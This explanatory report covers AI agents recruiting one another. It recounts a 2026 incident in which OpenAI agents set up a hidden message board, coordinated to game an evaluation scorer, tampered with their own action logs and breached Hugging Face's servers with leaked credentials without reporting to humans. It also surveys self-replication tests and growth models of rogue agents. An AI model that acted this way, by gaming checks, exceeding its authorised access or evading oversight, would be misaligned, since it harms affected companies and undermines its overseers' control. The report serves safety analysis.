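Refusal alone is a weak defence if the recruiter can keep asking. Suppose that training cuts the chance that an agent accepts from 50% to 1%. If no agent ever reports the recruiter, it will need about 100 approaches on average to find a helper, which is a small obstacle for software. If 1% of agents report it, the same training cuts its chance of finding a helper before the first report from 98% to 50%. Raising the reporting rate to 10% would lower that chance to about 9%.

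## The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents organised themselves

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to cooperate or given them a way to. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation.

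OpenAI and METR published the two main accounts of the incident on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to July, while METR's account concentrates on 7 to 13 July. METR's investigators were its own Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

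### A note asking for a file

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file for its task but couldn't reach it. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory, a shared store from which OpenAI's agents installed software. The note named the file and added "upload if found!" The agents had a common login for the store, so the agent didn't have to break in to leave the note.

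Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own requests, and the notes grew into a message board. The board had no directory of agents or descriptions of their skills. An agent posted what it needed, and any agent that looked in the store could answer.

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening. In late May, an internal team saw one agent using the message board and others accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the store as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store.

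OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, which erased the board. It also blocked the security flaw that agents had used to gain administrator access. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered.

### The board returns

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. In one of them, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

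By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store. An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started the board that became the main one. It had concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it was supposed to use could never reveal the flag. It had also noticed traces of other agents in the store, so it posted a message asking for ideas. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one agent wrote in its reasoning. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

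The first message was so short that an outsider would have struggled to understand it. METR suggests that the agents understood such messages because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. Near-copies like these need little briefing when recruited, but their decisions aren't independent.

Impossible tasks were a major reason agents went to the board. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part. Even so, most agents never found the board, and the 1,200 on it were at most about 6% of those that OpenAI launched.

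The board's return also suggests that erasing the messages did not remove the agents' tendency to write them. The model behind most of the activity had been in training while the first board existed. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced it and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI says that training reinforced the use of improvised channels.

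### Requests, offers and assignments

METR sorted the messages by their wording. The counts below are approximate and leave out many entries that METR couldn't classify, most of which were probably fragments of files.

| Type | Number, 7 to 13 July |
|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results and offers | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans, claims on tasks and vetoes | 3,810 |
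| Automated logs | 3,115 |

About a quarter of the total were questions or requests, and only 5% were explicit coordination. In much of the recruitment, one agent asked for something and another supplied it. For example, one agent asked another to share an attack that it thought would help with its task. The second said it had no such attack but could review the first agent's work, and listed what it would need to see. Agents with identical tasks also formed teams.

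Within hours, agents using the board had their first major result, a way to generate the flag for any ExploitGym task without using the specified flaw. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how each agent got its flag. Most of their joint work after that was an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't have.

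### Handing work to an agent with a larger budget

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the board, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. It introduced itself and asked for the first agent's notes. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research and posted a file of its findings. The newcomer learned from the file which checks it could skip.

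PHASEONE10841 gained compute for its project, because its successor could keep working long after PHASEONE10841's budget ran out. Neither agent seems to have had a skill that the other lacked.

The successor soon became a coordinator. It reasoned that it should delegate the work instead of trying to take it all on itself, and it sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it sent about 20% of the assignments on the board on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

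No person had given the coordinator authority over the other agents, and most assignments didn't come from it. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which could explain why they treated one another's messages as instructions. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover that question.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't watch the scorer at work. But the board let an agent arrange for information to reach the others after it had stopped. Several agents tried this on 9 July, with limited results. The coordinator then put other agents in charge of the project and told them to recruit agents that were near the end of their budgets.

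Many attempts failed before the organisers found a promising recruit, URI23816B, early on 11 July. About a dozen agents offered it files or corrections. After it submitted its answer, part of the command that started the scorer appeared on the board. This small discovery required a coordinator, agents to lead the project, a recruit willing to take a risk and a group of technical helpers.

Another recruit, an agent known as 53927, agreed to try something that might crash it permanently, while others watched the board for its report. No report came, and 53927's transcript ends just after the test. Within about ten minutes, the other agents were warning one another not to repeat it.

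Some recruits hesitated. The agent KAM1196A had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its own task, but then tried to delay it by two hours. This was the agent whose recruiter argued that it had no score left to lose. In its reasoning, KAM1196A weighed its remaining budget against "continuity and fairness" and decided to keep its promise, although METR couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment. Another agent still had a very large budget when others pressed it to end its run for the group's benefit. It eventually agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

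By their own reckoning, these agents gave up less than it might seem. They called themselves "poisoned", meaning that they had already seen the flag improperly and expected the scorer to fail them for it.

But that expectation was wrong, because the check didn't exist. Some recruits probably gave up tasks they could have passed. The recruiters seem to have held the same false belief, so this was a mistake and not a deception. Agents that share information can also spread errors, and here an error made recruitment easier.

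### The attack on Hugging Face

On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face of another model's attempts at similar tasks. It asked on the board whether anyone had a login. The next day, an agent called 38148c looked for one, found 14 users' credentials exposed online, and posted them.

Early on 11 July, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private files. A second agent repeated the result and posted it. A third dropped its earlier project, sent an alert and created a place on the board to organise the attack. The share of the board's agents that had joined rose from about 20% to over 90%. By the afternoon, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned Hugging Face.

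At about 16:00 UTC that day, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. It became one of several coordinators that assigned other agents to separate "lanes". According to OpenAI, agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Many of the agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably shut them down. All 11 agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. The attack continued without them, though traffic on the board fell. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were still taking private code and data later that day and on 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out. The credentials and tools that agents had posted were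 still on the board for others to use.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July. Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, lists this delay first among her main findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

### Why agents joined

METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined the attack, although some may have taken part only briefly.

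To find out why agents joined, METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every motive each one expressed.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting the scorer's code, information about it or access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
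| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that their task told them to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

According to the analysis, around 60 of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and roughly 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or transcripts. OpenAI emphasises the second motive more, and describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. METR and Redwood Research told Fortune that the agents already had a way to produce answers and attacked mainly to learn how to trick the scorer. The two accounts are partly compatible, because another agent's transcript could contain both a solution and clues about scoring.

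Only 25 of the 100 agents joined even partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. Most seem to have joined after reading about a breakthrough and deciding that it could be useful to them. Training agents to refuse direct requests from other agents might therefore have stopped few of them from joining.

Helping peers was tagged as a motive for only 21 agents, but METR found a tendency to help throughout the transcripts. Agents usually shared discoveries that were of no use for their own tasks, and METR noticed none that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. The low count may mean that agents rarely gave helping as a reason for joining this attack, or that the tagging missed cases where they did.

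### The few that held back

The agents generally knew that they were exceeding their instructions. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR describes one agent that refused to take part. It recognised that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. A second agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It did neither because of the ethical risk, but it kept using its other stolen credentials.

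On one occasion, the agents used the board to stop a proposed action. An agent found that it could send email, considered writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the others to consent or veto. Agent 38148c vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. The agents could evidently apply an ethical limit and enforce it on one another, but their choice of limit was strange, because 38148c had itself found the credentials and been the first to get into Hugging Face's files.

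METR also searched all of its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing. It found between three and six, and none of them did so. One thought that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another noted that it had no user to notify, and didn't look for another way to reach a human. Some agents instead posted their concerns on the board, where the readers were other agents. One of these had come across a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment.

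The agents had no obvious way to report, which partly excuses them for not doing so. OpenAI could learn more from future tests by giving agents a clear reporting channel and seeing whether they use it.

### What the group gained

METR believes the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They built easier versions of many of the programs they were supposed to attack, kept shared tools for reaching the internet, and pooled observations of the crashes that sometimes reset their machines. A single agent would have seen too few crashes to learn much from them.

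The experiments on the scorer provide the clearest case. An agent that stops when it submits can't learn what happens next, however capable it is or however large its budget, so it needs another agent that is still running. The gain came from having agents at different stages of their runs and didn't depend on any difference in skill.

The attack on Hugging Face is a less clear case. One agent, 38148c, found the credentials and made the first breakthrough, and JAN183411 made the next. 38148c learned what to look for from the board, and hundreds of other agents got its results there within hours. This made the attack faster and broader, but nobody has tested whether one persistent agent could have done similar damage with more time.

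The agents never reached their main goal during the period METR studied. They didn't find a general way to get past the scorer, and they never got the evaluation to use their easier programs. The coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the machines running the tasks, and assigned agents to look for a link. They found none, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest.

Some of the coordination was probably a distraction. One agent used the interval between two waves of crashes to predict another, and persuaded others to hurry their experiments, but the wave didn't come when predicted. METR says it is difficult to tell how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. METR also didn't closely examine their final submissions, so nobody knows whether the board raised their scores.

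An isolated agent that generated the flag and submitted it would have passed. For any agent that could do this, joining the board either added nothing to its capabilities as measured by ExploitGym or reduced them. But the group gained access to systems that OpenAI never meant it to reach, so a test that measured only scores would have missed almost everything important about the incident.

### How far the evidence goes

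About 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities, and never intended to release it. The agents ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, because the evaluation was meant to measure their full capabilities.

The incident combined tasks that nobody could solve, very large budgets, thousands of near-identical agents and a shared place to write. It is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary agents recruit one another, but much stronger evidence that recruitment on this scale can happen without anyone planning it.

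Some elements of the incident have also appeared at other companies. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed afterwards that their models had hacked real systems during testing. METR notes that other companies' agents have used improvised message boards. Neither report shows that another company's agents have organised anything comparable.

METR estimates that its transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the period it studied. It traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author. The agents also interfered with the records of their own actions. METR found only small-scale tests of this, but it can't rule out that it missed other cases.

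The analysis is less reliable than the data. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. METR found that they made mistakes it didn't catch for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that a deceptive upload to Hugging Face was malicious. METR warns that its examples may therefore make the agents in the incident look better-intentioned or better coordinated than they were.

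It also couldn't rule out that its AI assistants had lied, although it saw no sign of this. The raw counts of agents and messages depend less on the assistants' judgement than the tagged motives do. The number of agents that considered telling a human is somewhere in between, because people can check the few cases the search returned but not all the ones it may have missed.

OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the seven questions METR could investigate. The questions excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Because OpenAI had restricted access to the research model, METR couldn't run it under different conditions to test any explanation.

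OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR accepted no payment beyond the credits, but it acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

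Forlini points out that OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt. But METR says the instructions clearly limited agents to the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail, which makes it hard to blame the agents' behaviour on a misunderstanding of the rules.

### Power-seeking or overzealous task completion

The agents were misaligned by this report's definition, because they used means that their principal didn't want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. It is still disputed whether they were seeking power (access and resources for their own sake or for some longer-term purpose) or only trying too hard to pass a test.

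Most of the evidence suggests that the agents were mainly trying to succeed at the test. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an Astral Codex Ten essay published before the August reports, calls the episode a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. The later findings largely fit that reading. Nearly all of the 100 agents that joined wanted information about the scorer. The coordinator moved on from Hugging Face when it no longer seemed useful for the tasks. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. OpenAI's September statement, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

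A simple drive for self-preservation also does not easily explain why some recruits ended their own runs. An agent protecting its own future would have kept its remaining budget.

But the wish to pass their own tests doesn't fully explain what the agents did, because they also spent effort on other agents' tasks and on abilities that might be useful to the group in general. Two thirds of the sampled joiners wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. JAN183411 joined without a clear idea of what it would find, reasoning that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem". A group that collects access because it might be useful later is seeking power as a means to an end, even if every member's final goal is a test score.

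The agents probably sought power to complete their tasks, and had a learned habit of helping one another. The evidence doesn't suggest a long-term plan against OpenAI, although METR couldn't investigate what the agents would have done with different goals or opportunities. Agents like these should recruit mainly when they are stuck, and less when their tasks are solvable, as the 93% figure suggests. Agents that wanted power for its own sake would have a reason to recruit even when their work was going well.

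It made much less difference to Hugging Face, whose servers were just as compromised as they would have been if the agents had wanted to harm the company.

Some descriptions of the incident go well beyond this evidence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spoke of three successive "AI civilisations", a framing that Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, criticised as anthropomorphic. Her objection is also a reason for caution about words such as "sacrifice" and "peers", many of which come from the agents' own messages. Models learn from human writing and can produce the language of loyalty whether or not they have anything like the feeling. The incident matters for judging the risk either way, because one agent's message led another to give up its task.

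### OpenAI's view of communication between agents

OpenAI says that communication between agents isn't harmful in itself. It trains its models to work together through an official tool, which speeds up their work. OpenAI attributes the trouble in July to agents with separate tasks communicating through a channel that nobody had provided for that purpose.

This position is reasonable, and it matches the distinction between delegation and recruitment. Banning all communication would also give up the benefits of using teams of agents on tasks that can be divided well.

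OpenAI believes that the improvised channels arose because the models generalised from training with the official tool. In that training, they learned that working with other agents is useful, but they didn't reliably learn to do so only with permission. If that explanation is right, training agents to delegate well can also make them more inclined to recruit, unless the training is just as careful to teach them to ask for permission first.

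OpenAI now plans to train agents to resist messages that arrive through unverified channels, and to treat unauthorised coordination as a reason to escalate an incident. It has also extended the automated monitoring of agents' reasoning, and says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight when it improved its methods for detecting this kind of behaviour, so the monitor may do less well on new kinds of coordination. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and in June OpenAI's staff had traced an alert to the message board and let the evaluation continue.

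## How recruitment differs from self-replication

OpenAI's agents found helpers that were already running. An AI could also make its own helpers by copying itself, and researchers were studying that possibility years before July 2026. ARC Evals was testing for it when GPT-4 hired the TaskRabbit worker. Either route could turn one misaligned agent into many, but the two have different requirements, and a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent the other.

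### What self-replication needs

An AI that copies itself needs access to its own weights. An agent running on an open model can download them, as anyone can. For Qwen3.5-122B, one of the open models that Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the weights take up about 119 gigabytes. An agent running on a commercial model such as Claude normally can't read its own weights, because the model runs on servers the developer controls and only its output leaves them. It would have to steal the weights or train a substitute.

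The copy then needs suitable hardware. Qwen3.5-122B ran on two H100s, a type of data-centre chip, while the smaller Qwen3.6-27B ran on one older A100. The strongest commercial models are much larger. Some may have more than 5 trillion parameters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*), and models of that size have to run in data centres.

Somebody also has to pay for the hardware. Air and colleagues put the rental price at $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s and $1 to $2 for an A100. Running one copy continuously for a month would cost roughly $3,600 to $5,800 on the H100s, or $700 to $1,400 on the A100. An AI without money would have to earn some or break into other people's machines.

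Finally, the copies have to survive attempts to shut them down, either by staying hidden or by spreading faster than people can remove them. A machine's owner can switch it off, and a cloud company can close an account.

A recruiter can avoid all four requirements because a recruit already has weights and hardware, its own principal pays for them, and nobody has a reason to shut it down while it seems to be doing its normal job. But the recruiter has to get the recruit to help.

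### Tests up to 2025

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. This threat could be serious even if rogue AIs couldn't take over just by multiplying. Governments and companies could probably keep them from using most of the world's AI chips, and doing great damage would probably take further abilities or far more resources.

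In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which divides self-replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new hardware, and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would score above 50%. The institute tested the steps separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o performed well at obtaining compute but less consistently on the other tasks.

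Pan and colleagues (2025) tested self-copying as a single task. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 70% of the time, but the researchers had given it direct access to the machine it was copying itself to. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) count this study as weak evidence for autonomous replication and RepliBench as weak evidence against it. They call the combined evidence "speculative" because the two studies conflict, and they note that neither showed an AI sustaining replication through a realistic series of obstacles. Their review covers models only up to mid-2025, and the tests have since become much harder.

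Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally listed it among the capability thresholds that would trigger stronger safeguards. The company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

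### The 2026 tests

In a paper from the research group Palisade, Air and colleagues combined hacking and copying in one test. They told an agent to break into a server, find the login details stored there and install a working model on it. The server ran a web application with one deliberate flaw, which the agent had to find for itself. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused.

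| Model running the agent | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the server | Installed a working model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 43 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 of 40 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 124 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 58% | 33% |

The Claude models could already hack this server in 2025, so nearly all of their improvement was in installing the model. Qwen3.5-122B failed most often at the handover, when the agent that broke in was supposed to launch a helper to do the copying. It took control of the server in 30 runs but started a helper in only 15 of them, and nine ended with a working copy.

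A copy could also attack the next server. With Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9% at the second server and 6% at the third. Each server had a different flaw, so the falling rates don't show that the copies were getting worse. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, after a single prompt.

The test left out much of what would make self-replication hard in practice. The researchers told the agent which server to attack, gave that server no defensive software, and stored its login details where the web application could reach them. They also supplied servers with the right chips, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with such chips is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The copies didn't have to pay for anything or survive a search by the servers' owners.

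Another project looked at cheaper hardware. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a prototype worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) by researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions. The worm runs an open model on machines it has infected and uses it to work out how to attack others. Infected devices too weak to run the model send their queries to infected machines that can. According to Gizmodo, the worm took about five days to infect half of its test network.

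In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether household devices would be enough for self-replication. They split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. It ran at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 1,400 an hour. In a separate test on eight simulated Android devices, GLM-5.2, a large open model, installed a working model on all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but couldn't complete the sequence. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

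This result is weaker evidence of self-replication than it first appears. Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) specifies that GLM-5.2 was installing a different model with 8 billion parameters. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the controlling model ran elsewhere. Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) notes that the researchers called their results an upper bound because the devices accepted commands without a password. Gregory Kurtzer, a software executive whom Nolan quotes, complained that the researchers had told the programs to spread. That would be a good objection to a claim about propensity, but the instruction is reasonable in a test of capability.

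There is some evidence on how often models try to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5%. They also cite a study in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when given access to a cluster of machines and put under pressure to keep a service running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher version, in which an automated process keeps scaling the service down. In these service tests, copying is a way to complete the task, much as recruitment was for the OpenAI agents. The UK institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations up to 2025, although the success rate it measured rose from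 5% to 60% in two years.

### The two routes compared

| | Self-replication | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Need for weights | The AI must copy its own | None |
| Source of compute | Rented or stolen machines | The recruit's principal |
| Whether goals carry over | Mostly, if the instructions are copied too | Only if the recruit happens to share them |
| Range of abilities | The same as the original's | Whatever the recruits can do and reach |
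| Traces left | Large file transfers, heavy chip use, new model servers | Messages and tasks, often split between organisations' records |
| What stops growth | Too few affordable or vulnerable machines, and owners removing copies | Refusals, reports, departures and too few suitable agents |
| What survives if the first agent is shut down | Every working copy | The recruits, but the project only if one of them continues it |

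An important practical difference is that self-replication leaves more noticeable traces. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that security experts think moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues are less confident, because companies that work with AI move large models all the time, and their agents used several transfer methods. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Still, a defender has a large, unusual transfer to look for. The county archive's log, by contrast, would record its agent answering a query and fetching a map, which it does every day.

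### New abilities and loyalty

If an agent can't read eighteenth-century handwriting, a thousand copies of it can't either. Copies are useful when a task divides into many similar parts, or when the original succeeds occasionally and can recognise a success. When the agent lacks a particular skill or login, one recruit that has it may be more useful than a thousand copies.

Copies can learn from one another, however. Zhou and Freeman had small models leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that the first generation set up a model 45% of the time, and the most successful later generation did so 84% of the time. The weights stayed the same, so the gain came from information that earlier copies collected. Recruits can also share notes, as the OpenAI agents did on their message board.

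Copies on cheap hardware may also add little computing power. Wallstreetcn reports an estimate that two million infected devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, which together would match the output of about 40 H100s. The true figure would be lower if each copy ran at the 0.39 tokens a second measured in the test. Renting 40 H100s would cost about $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. A single recruit with a generous budget at a large company might spend more. However, the infected devices would be much harder to switch off because they have no central point of control.

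Copies are more likely to be loyal than recruited agents, because they have the same weights as the original and, if they also get the same instructions, will usually pursue the same goal. But a copy also keeps the original's safety training, and may refuse an order that the original accepted. In the attacks on the third server, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 327 of 421 runs, although it was running on a server that an earlier copy of itself had set up. The researchers varied the wording of the prompt, which probably explains some of the refusals.

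A recruit's help is usually narrower than a copy's. The recruit may do one errand without knowing about the larger goal, then go back to its principal's work. That is enough for a recruiter that wants a login, but one that wants its project to continue after it is shut down needs recruits that adopt the project, like the OpenAI agent that took over PHASEONE10841's research.

### A simple growth model

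Recruitment can also spread if recruits enlist others. Suppose every agent in a group contacts *c* new agents a day, a share *a* of those accepts, and a share *l* of the group leaves each day because their tasks end, their budgets run out or their principals intervene. If the group has *N*ₜ members on day *t*, the next day it has

*N*ₜ₊₁ = *N*ₜ(1 + *ac* − *l*).

The group grows at first only if members recruit new agents faster than existing members leave (*ac* > *l*). In a hypothetical group where each member contacts five agents a day and 20% of members leave each day, growth starts when more than 4% of the contacted agents accept. If 10% accept, the group grows 30% a day and doubles in a little under three days.

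That pace can't last, because more and more contacts would reach agents that have already joined. If the group picks agents at random from a fixed pool, and those that leave can rejoin, it stops growing at a share of the pool equal to

1 − *l*/(*ac*),

which is 60% here. For a pool of 310 agents, the number of valid public Agent Cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found, that would be 186.

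The result depends heavily on the assumption that every recruit becomes a recruiter. If only the original agent makes contacts, each day it gains half a recruit on average and loses a fifth of those it has, so the number levels off at 2.5. The archive's agent had no reason to enlist anyone else after fetching the map. The July incident was closer to the case where recruits recruit others, because agents that accepted assignments often passed parts of them on to other agents.

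As the group grows, it also risks being reported. A group that began with one agent and grew 30% a day would make its hundredth contact on the eighth day, when it had only six or seven members. If each contact independently had a 1% chance of leading to a report, there would be a 63% chance of at least one report by then.

Self-replication on rented hardware has an extra condition, because each copy must cover its own computing cost before it can pay for another. Suppose a copy earns *v* dollars a day, costs *k* to run, and spends all its profit on new copies that cost *F* each to start. If a share *s* of copies is lost each day, then

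*N*ₜ₊₁ = *N*ₜ(1 + (*v* − *k*)/*F* − *s*).

Renting an A100 at $1.50 an hour costs $36 a day. If starting a new copy of the AI also costs $36 and 20% of copies are lost each day, each copy must earn more than $43.20 a day for the population to grow, and $54 for it to grow by 30% a day. If each copy earns $40 a day, the population shrinks because the $4 left after rent doesn't cover the $7.20 per copy needed to replace losses.

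An AI that steals its compute doesn't pay rent, so the recruitment equation describes it reasonably well if attacks replace requests and *a* is the success rate of an attack. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double within days, which is comparable to the 30% example. Recruitment also costs money, but other people pay, and the cost matters to the recruiter when a principal notices the bill and stops the recruit, which raises *l*.

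### Mixed cases

An agent can recruit separately launched instances of its own model, as the OpenAI agents did. It then gets helpers that think much as it does, without having to copy any weights. But these instances start with their own tasks and may answer to other principals, so they are less dependable than copies made for the purpose. If they all run on a model that one company hosts, that company can stop them all by switching the model off. A group of recruits running on several companies' models would survive the loss of one model.

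The commercial models in the Palisade test are another mix of recruitment and replication. Since Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't reach its own weights, it installed Qwen3.5-122B. This counted as replication in the test, but the new agent had different weights and might not pursue the same goals in the same way. A misaligned agent that did this without permission would be creating its own recruit. It would need hardware, as a replicator does, and could be no surer of the new agent's loyalty than a recruiter could. However, it could choose the model and write the instructions, and no other principal would be supervising the new agent.

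An agent might also copy a different agent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, treats the peer-preservation results as relevant to self-preservation because some models moved another model's weights to a different server. The copied model did nothing to cause this. But if an agent asked another to move its weights, recruitment would be a step in self-replication, and the recruit would supply the access that the first agent lacked.

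### Whether protecting weights prevents recruitment

Developers can make weights harder to steal by restricting which people and programs can read them and by limiting how much data can leave the servers. Neither measure does much directly against recruitment, since a request to another agent contains no weights. A 1,000-byte message is less than a hundred-millionth of the size of Qwen3.5-122B's weights, so a data limit strict enough to prevent their theft could still let through millions of requests. These measures also can't protect the weights of open models, which are already public. Some agents in the Palisade test downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, without anyone suggesting it.

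Protecting weights does help indirectly. If an agent can recruit but can't get its weights out, its developer can still shut it down, along with any recruits running on the same hosted model. Shutting them down wouldn't end a project that agents on other models had taken over. Protecting weights would also help less against a rogue deployment on the developer's own machines, where the weights don't have to leave the company.

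Recruitment can weaken the protection of a model's weights, because an agent that can't read them may be able to ask one that can, such as an agent that maintains the servers. A developer therefore has to consider which agents can send requests to those with access, as well as which agents have access.

In the growth model, limiting outside contacts lowers *c*, training agents to refuse improper requests lowers *a*, and closer supervision by principals raises *l*. Safeguards against weight theft don't change any of the three. In the example where 10% of agents accept and 20% of members leave each day, limiting each member to one new contact a day would make the group shrink. The same limit would barely slow a recruiter that needs only one agent with the right password.

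## Threat models that run through recruitment

An agent with a borrowed password can do some damage, but causing a catastrophe would take many more steps. There are three main accounts of how recruitment could lead to one. Agents inside an AI company could set up a hidden operation and recruit later, stronger models. An agent working for an ordinary customer could recruit strangers' agents for tasks that each look harmless on their own. People could deliberately launch groups of agents to attack others. Some of the steps in each account have already happened.

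### A rogue deployment inside an AI company

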